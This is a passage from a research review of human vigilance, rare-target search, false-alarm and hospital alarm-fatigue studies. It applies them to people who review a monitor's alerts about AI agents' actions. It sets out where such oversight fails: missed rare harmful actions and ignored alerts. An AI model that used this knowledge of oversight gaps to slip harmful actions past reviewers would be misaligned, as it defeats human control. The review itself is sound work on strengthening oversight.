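Some of these losses may be artifacts of measurement. Suppose a watcher reports 80% of signals and 1% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of 3.2. The watcher then becomes more cautious and reports only 63% of signals. If the watcher's ability hasn't changed, the false alarm rate should fall to about 0.2%. But in a block of 100 non-signals, that means going from one false alarm to, usually, none. An experimenter who recorded 1% both times would calculate that d′ had fallen to 2.7, even though the watcher can tell signals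 from non-signals as well as before.

Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it by giving people more chances to raise false alarms. People picked out words for four-legged animals, and one group also occasionally saw words for other animals. When the researchers compared responses to these lures with responses to the targets, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur, but think it is unjustified to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

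A third possibility is that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated the three explanations by varying signal strength. If watchers grow cautious, they need a stronger signal before they respond. If they lose sensitivity, they distinguish less sharply between weak and strong signals. If their attention lapses, they miss even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a task performed by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

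Later studies found stronger evidence for growing caution and lapses than for lost sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the same method to data from 553 people on another task and found that changes in caution and lapses explained the decline. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* repeated this kind of experiment online and found decisive evidence of lapses, strong evidence of caution and only weak evidence of lost sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, again found growing caution.

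A manager could look for the same patterns in an alert queue. Reviewers who have become too reluctant to refuse actions will mostly approve doubtful ones, while reviewers who have stopped reading will also approve obviously bad ones.

### Drained, bored or well informed

According to resource theory, keeping watch uses up attention faster than the mind can restore it. The older underload theory holds that watchers have too little to do, so their arousal drops. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding. These ratings count against the underload theory but don't rule it out, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull may take effort. Resource theory makes few exact predictions, and *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls it "qualitative and vague".

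Another account, the resource-control model, combines parts of both. In this model, people's control over their attention weakens and more of their attention goes to mind-wandering. Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues (2021) use it to interpret their results in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*.

The decline may also partly reflect learning. People often start a session expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation for much of the growing caution.

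These accounts have different implications for a reviewer's shift. If attention drains with use, reviewers need rest and a limit on demanding work. If they are bored, a different task may help as much as rest, and a very quiet queue could make the problem worse. If their minds wander, a brief interruption may be enough to refocus them. If they have correctly learned that signals are rare, a break won't change that expectation.

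In one early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Such short breaks seem more likely to help by refocusing attention than by restoring depleted mental resources. But in another experiment, which interrupted people after 40 minutes, longer interruptions improved response times more than shorter ones, as resource theory would predict. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the decline has several simultaneous causes, whose relative importance varies with the task. Frequent short breaks are therefore a reasonable precaution, but we can't derive a maximum shift length for reviewing alerts from these experiments.

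Newer evidence supports giving feedback. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), some people received periodic feedback during an 18-minute task. Their sensitivity fell by 0.40 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.09 for people without feedback, and they became less cautious than the others. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial can strengthen the bias against reporting rare targets, but this doesn't contradict the newer result because the timing of the feedback differed. In their analysis, feedback after a whole block had no reliable effect on the bias, though all the evidence on block feedback came from one publication.

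### Rare targets that stay on the screen

People in a search experiment can look for as long as they want, so a target can't vanish before they notice it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives this as the reason researchers couldn't simply apply the vigilance results to radiologists and airport screeners. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity still mattered by varying the share of images that contained a target in an artificial baggage-screening task.

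Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), using millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of trials.

The best field evidence comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

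The table gives the share of targets people missed in each study. The figures for the game come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, and those for the 2005 experiment come from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

| Task | Rare targets | Missed | Commoner targets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
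| Artificial baggage screening | 1% of images | 30% | 50% of images | 7% |
| Breast screening | about 1% of cases | 30% | 50% of cases | 12% |
| Smartphone game | under 0.15% of trials | 73% | over 1% of trials | 8% |

The radiologists could see most of the cancers that they missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists' false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

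Greater caution does not seem to explain the whole gap. The laboratory rates give a d′ of about 1.8. If the radiologists had kept that sensitivity in the clinic and only become more cautious, they would have missed about 17% of cancers at a 20% false positive rate, but they missed 30%. This calculation is rough because there were only 50 cancers, and the two settings differed in more than prevalence. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, and they read all the cases in about three hours. Still, lapses or hurried reading may have contributed to the misses along with caution.

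Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 laboratory comparisons and found a large average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

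People may also notice some of their own misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and often press "absent" just before they realize the target was there. When searchers could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation of the effect more directly. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Once the statistical models accounted for mind-wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

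If that is right, breaks might reduce misses of rare targets as well as the decline over a long watch. But mind-wandering can't explain the whole pattern, because it made "absent" answers slower, while people in the low-prevalence group gave those answers faster. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has a direct effect too, and the margins between their best models were small.

### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

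In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar failures by other researchers. Showing searchers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Results for having two people search the same display are mixed.

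The effect disappeared completely when experimenters asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target. People frequently chose the target when it was present, but they also chose an item in every other display, and the great majority of displays had no target. The effect returned when another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen really was the target.

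A monitor and its reviewer divide their work similarly. The monitor flags suspicious actions, and the reviewer decides whether they are harmful. In the experiment one person did both steps, so the result may not apply to them. But it suggests that reviewers can fail to recognize a harmful action even when the monitor flags it.

Changing the incentives has worked better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets reduced the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* found that motivating people and giving them false feedback also reduced it. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which feedback exaggerated searchers' misses. In one on mammograms, this made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who misled reviewers like this would also risk losing their trust.

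### Planted threats at the airport

Airports have long used threat image projection to make threats less rare for screeners. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

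The system records where every artificial knife is, so it can measure how often a screener misses one. Normal work can't provide this measurement, because a screener who misses a real knife may never find out. But the score shows how well a screener finds the planted images, which may not match how well they find real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some of the images look unrealistic, because of visible flaws or an implausible scenario. A screener who learned to notice such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

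It is less certain whether planted images help people find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports with the system than at airports without it. The screeners also found the work more engaging. However, the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings produce it.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle in the laboratory. People searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in 10% of them. In one condition, the experimenters mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, which raised the overall prevalence to 25%, and gave feedback after each added display. People found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

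The benefit depended on which targets the experimenters planted. In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in another experiment may explain this result, because early in each search people looked more at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. If an airport planted mostly guns, screeners might therefore look more at gun-like shapes without getting much better at finding explosives.

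In the last experiment, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 71% to 79%, and it rose even among people who received no feedback. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could have been chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect that kind of target more often.

Planting known cases isn't always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them in simulated breast screening led to no more cancers being detected than having two people read each case. A company considering test alerts for its agent reviewers would face a similar choice between planting them and having two people review each alert.

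### From search displays to alert queues

The prevalence a reviewer faces is the positive predictive value of the alerts, which in the earlier example was 3.8% for the strict threshold and 0.2% for the loose one. Most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used rates between 2% and 5%, a range that includes the strict threshold's rate. The loose threshold's rate is closer to that of the rarest items in the smartphone game, and few laboratory experiments have tested rates below 1%.

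A filtered queue can still contain extremely rare kinds of harm. Suppose 4% of alerts are real and one in 50 of those involves a stolen password. A reviewer would see one stolen password in 1,250 alerts, or 0.08%, which is below the game's 0.15% cutoff for ultra-rare items. Players found each item about as well as its own frequency would suggest, so a reviewer who often catches deleted files might still miss a stolen password.

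The time per decision differs greatly between these visual searches and the review of an agent's actions. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes screeners who decide within seconds, and Becker's searchers took about three seconds to reject a display of 12 letters. A reviewer may spend minutes reading an agent's commands and the user's request. Pressing the wrong key in haste should matter little in that kind of review, though it could matter for an approval prompt that one click dismisses.

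An alert also shows the reviewer where to look. In the eye-tracking experiment, people missed about 32% of targets in the block of displays without planted targets, and in more than half of those misses they never looked at the target. An alert that highlights the suspicious command should prevent many such misses, but it can't prevent those in which a person looks at the target and rejects it.

Reviewing commands also involves reading and reasoning, which vigilance researchers have studied less. Only 39 of the 138 conditions in See and colleagues' meta-analysis used letters, numbers or other symbols, and later experiments with such tasks have given less consistent results than those with lights and tones. Alerts arrive more slowly than the flashes and tones in most of these experiments, so the large losses of sensitivity found in fast tasks may not apply to reviewing them.

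Reviewers of ambiguous actions may also make the opposite mistake. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, they started to include milder cases in it. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful action and never learns whether past decisions were right could likewise start to refuse actions they would once have approved. In two recent search tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias against reporting rare targets without causing people to broaden the target category. Across search experiments in general, the bias tended to be weaker without feedback but still present. Judging whether a vague request authorized a deletion is probably more like the sorting task than like finding a T among Ls.

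## Experiments on alarms that are often wrong

In the experiments that follow, a machine raises the alarm, and the experimenters vary how often it is right. These experiments come closer to measuring how distrust affects a reviewer than the search experiments, in which people had to find the target themselves. The results depend a lot on whether people can check an alarm before they respond, and on what else they have to do at the time.

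### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks, as he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one experiment, three successive warnings came before the shock, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz looked at how false alarms affected people's fear and their protective behavior, which need not change together.

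Later researchers took the term "cry-wolf effect" from this work. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, give the extreme example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas alarm had been inhibited for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different positive predictive values. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, but people became clearly slower when only 25% were.

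### Matching the odds

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered roughly a quarter of all alarms. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

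Matching never gives the lowest total loss for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real and a needless response counts as a loss of 1. The table compares three policies when a miss also counts as a loss of 1 and when it counts as a loss of 50.

| Policy | Real alarms missed | Needless responses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
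|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Answer 25 at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 956 |
| Ignore every alarm | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1,250 |

Each additional alarm answered changes the expected loss by the same amount, so the best policy is always to answer all of them or none. If a quarter of alarms are real, answering all of them is better once a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response. If a miss is 50 times as bad, matching, or answering a random quarter of them, leads to almost 13 times the expected loss of answering everything. A reviewer who matched in this way on the 483 alerts from Anthropic's cascade, refusing 17% of them at random, would stop only about 14 of the 83 harmful actions.

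People match in many other settings too. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe research suggesting that matching is an instinctive response that people can sometimes overrule. Manzey and colleagues suspect that their participants were reluctant to ignore every alarm, so they answered some.

Group averages can also make matching look more common than it is. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, students answered 16% of all alarms on average in the second half of the session, which looks close to matching. But among the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and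 three answered nearly all of them. A company that looks only at its reviewers' average refusal rate could miss the same split.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this experiment because a miss and a needless response carried the same point penalty, and ignoring them left the students more time for their other task. The same policy would be reckless if a miss could destroy a company's data.

### When people can check

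In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let another 80 students look up the true state of a container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the two groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true, two of 32 students ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session. Most checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten were false.

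The students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true. They more often followed the more trustworthy alarms without checking. They seemed more willing to risk a needless response than a miss, even though both carried the same penalty.

Checking took time from the students' other work. When half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 19% fewer orders than the students in the first experiment, who couldn't check. A third experiment nearly doubled the length of a check to 14 seconds, but people checked only slightly less.

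Adding a third simultaneous task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were true, students ignored far more alarms than with two tasks, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored over 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

This matters for where a company sends its alerts. A reviewer whose only job is to judge alerts is in roughly the same position as the students in the second experiment, while a programmer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work is closer to those in the fourth. Both may do worse than the students did, because a check in the simulation always revealed the truth within seconds, and reading an agent's commands may not. The experiments also never tested a rate of true alarms below 10%, and both thresholds in the earlier example gave a lower rate than that.

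### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

A monitor also affects what people do when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not acting when it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, so false alarms would damage it. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong, so misses would damage it.

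The two values can differ greatly. In the table of 100,000 agent actions, only 17% of the alerts were for harmful actions, but 99,500 of the 99,517 actions that raised no alert were harmless, a negative predictive value of 99.98%. A programmer could reasonably distrust the alerts and still assume that an action without one is safe, although 17 of the 100 harmful actions raised no alert.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses each affect only one kind of response. They assigned 32 students to four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were right in 60% of trials, one making only false alarms and the other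 only misses.

| Aid | True alarms, as a share of all alarms | Failure-free trials, as a share of silent trials | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time when an alarm was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.0 | 0.9 seconds (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 3.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| False alarms only | 56% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.7 seconds |
| Misses only | 100% | 56% | 2.6 | 0.4 seconds |

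Misses had the effects that Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid, but they controlled the target less well, probably because they kept looking at the gauge.

False alarms damaged both kinds of response. Students took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with a perfect aid, and they judged failures less accurately than students with no aid at all. They also controlled the target worse while the aid was silent. The aid was silent only when nothing had failed, so they had no need to watch the gauge then, but they apparently did. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already tracked pilots' eyes in a drone simulation for *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms made those pilots look more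 at the instruments the alarm monitored and less at their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. False alarms may be disruptive, since the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms in 80 trials. They are also more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is faulty. Or people may check the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, though in this experiment they were slower.

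Each group had about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms affect reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that they do. In their first experiment, all participants trusted the silence when its negative predictive value was 86% or higher, however many false alarms there were. But they count Meyer's own later experiment with Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among those that challenge the idea that reliance and compliance are independent.

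Being busy seems to make people rely more on an alarm's silence. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students could check cases for themselves. When the negative predictive value was 93%, meaning that 93% of silent cases had no problem, they checked up to about 40% of silent cases without an extra task and about 9% with one. A busy programmer may likewise stop looking at what an agent does between alerts, and will have little reason to start again if the monitor rarely misses anything.

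### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on imperfect aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, that the aid classifies correctly, so the figure should not be read as the minimum share of alarms that must be correct.

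According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon chose 16 studies in which people could see all the raw information that the aid used and knew that it made mistakes, and in which the experiment included a group without an aid. The estimate therefore concerns tasks that a person can do unaided. An aid can do harm in such tasks because people keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it, a tendency that *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also describes. But nobody could read 100,000 agent actions a day, so a company with that much traffic can't realistically work without a monitor.

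Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65%, close to the original figure, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to support a precise minimum standard. They found no statistically reliable link between an aid's positive predictive value and its benefit, but the studies were too few and too varied to rule one out.

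Even a precise crossover would be of little use for rare events, because reliability includes the times a monitor is correctly silent. Anthropic's cascade would classify 99,583 of the 100,000 actions correctly, a reliability of 99.6%, though five out of six alerts are false. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across the groups, while reliability ranged only from about 61% to 76%. The two imperfect aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had the same reliability, but one aid's alarms were true 56% of the time and the other's were always true, and people responded to them very differently.

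Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their result to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software easily exceeded the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, but fell short if they counted none of them. An agent monitor's reliability would likewise depend on how many routine actions, such as reading a file, the company counted.

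### Air traffic controllers

An automatic alert warns air traffic controllers two or three minutes before two aircraft are predicted to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true and when, if at all, an aircraft changed course. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

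The most likely explanation is the controllers' own monitoring. They watched the same traffic as the software and often acted before it issued an alert. Ruskin and colleagues credit the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their work. They add that false alerts may have kept controllers better informed about the traffic, a benefit Breznitz had also proposed. An alert about two aircraft that pass safely can still draw their attention to a pair worth watching.

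The share of true alerts was also fairly high, at 53%. Getty and colleagues still found mostly quick responses at 39%, so the laboratory results would not have predicted a strong cry-wolf effect on average. With only about 260 true alerts across five facilities, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Other aviation researchers have found higher rates of unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so a nuisance alert in their study is slightly different from a false alert. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict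 alerts (99%) from a West African system as false. We can infer little about how controllers respond to a false-alert rate that high from the absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47%.

UXPA's *Safer Skies*, an article by researchers who worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes their analysis, which the agency commissioned in 2006 after a series of accidents and incidents in which air traffic controllers seemed not to have seen or heard alerts. The researchers found that many alerts got no response, but none of those they examined led to an error. As in the 2009 study, most responses came before the alert. A controller who doesn't respond after an alert may therefore have already solved the problem, and a simple response rate would wrongly count this as neglect.

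Reviewers of agent alerts have less protection than the controllers did, because a reviewer usually first sees an agent's work when the alert arrives, whereas a controller follows the traffic throughout a shift. A programmer who has followed the agent's session from the start is better protected than such a reviewer, at least while working with a single agent.

### Alarms that show how likely a problem is

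In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alarms that show how likely a problem is, not just that a score has passed a threshold. People performed a tracking task while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The automated alerts improved performance on both tasks. Showing the likelihood could help people divide their attention and weigh the evidence, and it didn't necessarily demand more attention than a simple alarm.

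An alarm's urgency is how bad the problem would be or how soon someone must act, which is different from how likely the alarm is to be true. The alarms in Bliss's experiment had three levels of urgency, marked by color and sound. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same 138 students, reports that urgency had only a modest effect on response rates. If a monitor labels an alert "critical" without showing how likely it is to be true, the reviewer has to guess that likelihood.

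Later tests of likelihood alarms gave mixed results. Colcombe ran four experiments with a cockpit display that warns pilots about nearby aircraft, comparing two-stage and three-stage alerts. Lowering the alert threshold caused more false alarms and worse performance on the other tasks, and adding a third stage did not make up for this. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also found three-level alerts no better than two-level ones. But Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information.

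These results may be compatible. Someone looking at a traffic display can judge a conflict directly, so a likelihood label adds little, while someone who has only the alarm depends entirely on the label. Agent reviewers are in between, because they can read the commands but may not know what the user wanted.

When there are too many alerts to read, reviewers can also use likelihood labels to decide where to start. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses both of its thresholds, labeling alerts above the strict one "likely" and those between the two "possible". Each day reviewers would get 208 likely alerts, eight of them real, and about 4,800 possible alerts, one or two of them real. They could check the likely alerts properly. About one in 3,200 possible alerts would be real, far below any rate in these experiments, and a reviewer who ignored them all would still stop at least as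 many harmful actions as with the strict threshold alone.

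## Observations of alarms and nurses on hospital wards

Researchers studying alarms on hospital wards record the alarms, work out afterwards which ones mattered, and compare that with what the nurses did. They can't isolate causes as cleanly as in a laboratory experiment, where the experimenters decide which alarms are true, but they can watch experienced staff deal with alarms on which a life may depend.

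### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 intensive care beds for 31 days in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Seventeen patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, roughly one for every 22,000 audible alarms.

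Four nurse scientists then examined all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. They checked the heart trace against the patient's other signals. For example, if the monitor signaled a stopped heart while the blood pressure trace still showed a pulse, the alarm was false. Pairs of them independently labeled 300 of the alarms and agreed on 95%. They judged 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms false. The false alarm rate was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping, and 97% for a slow rhythm from the heart's lower chambers.

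The 88.8% covers only the six kinds of alarm, though it is often taken as a general figure for hospital alarms. Those six kinds made up about 3% of the audible alarms, and the nurse scientists did not label any alarms for low oxygen or high blood pressure. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%, so the figure could have been quite different with another patient in that bed.

It is hard to choose a delay that removes brief true alarms without postponing urgent ones. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening. They came from six patients, five of whom died. A 30-second delay would have removed 93% of the 168 alarms, but the rest would have sounded half a minute into a cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay too extreme. A ten-second delay would have removed 85%.

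### Settings, patients and algorithms

Some of the excess alarms came from limits that didn't suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the fast rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

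Other false alarms occurred because a pacemaker or a fault in the heart's electrical wiring can make normal beats look like a dangerous rhythm. The monitors had a pacemaker mode, but nurses had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

The algorithms also failed to use all the available evidence. Each monitor recorded the heart from seven angles, called leads. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a weak signal in six leads, so the monitor missed heartbeats and reported pauses, although the seventh lead showed the beats clearly. At least one lead showed heartbeats in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart. Poor signal quality affected only 9% of the false alarms.

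A few alarms no longer served a purpose. The monitors flagged extra heartbeats 854,901 times, more than any other event. Doctors treated these beats with drugs until a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The San Francisco hospital had silenced these alarms, but its monitors still displayed them 24 years after the trial was published.

An agent monitor could fail in similar ways. A default rule may not suit one team's work, or the monitor may evaluate a command without accounting for the user's request. One patient or one setting can produce thousands of alarms, so a company with too many alerts should check whether a few agents or rules cause most of them before changing the threshold for everyone.

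### Newer counts

Alarm counts differ partly because researchers count different things. The San Francisco monitors produced about 1,250 alarms per occupied bed per day if silent messages are included, nearly seven times the audible figure. Liu and colleagues cite about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and up to 1,503. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 a day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. Most alarms in the San Francisco result were false, but that result covers only six types of rhythm alarm, and a valid alarm may still need no action.

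The share of alarms that are actionable is a better guide to a nurse's day. Klopfenstein and colleagues put this share below 23% in intensive care. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports a range of under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, and 1% on the only children's ward for which it gives a figure. By comparison, 3.8% of alerts from the simulated monitor with the strict threshold were real, a lower share than on the adult wards but a higher one than on the children's ward.

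The problem was different in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals, where Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months (*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*). About six in seven were technical, meaning the monitor couldn't read a vital sign, often because of a suspected loose sensor. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average, which works out to 17 to 18 alarms an hour for each nurse.

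### Cameras in the patients' rooms

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, studied whether so many alarms change how nurses respond, which alarm counts can't show. They mounted up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward.

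They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They included only alarms that could signal a threat to life and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they also counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous 120 minutes. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model they fitted to all the response times.

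| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 90% (minutes) | Modeled response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
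| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

The modeled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The observed times on the ward were more mixed. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, faster than in the other two groups, but they took more than an hour to answer one in ten. They seem to have answered many alarms as quickly as before and left more of the others for a very long time, rather than slowing down uniformly.

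The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours probably differs in other ways from one whose monitor sounds ten times, and that patient's nurse may be busier. The differences between the middle and highest groups could also be due to chance.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study relating alarm load to response time. In it, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. However, they detected no link between exposure to false alarms and response time, which is odd if distrust slowed the nurses down.

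### The larger study finds no link

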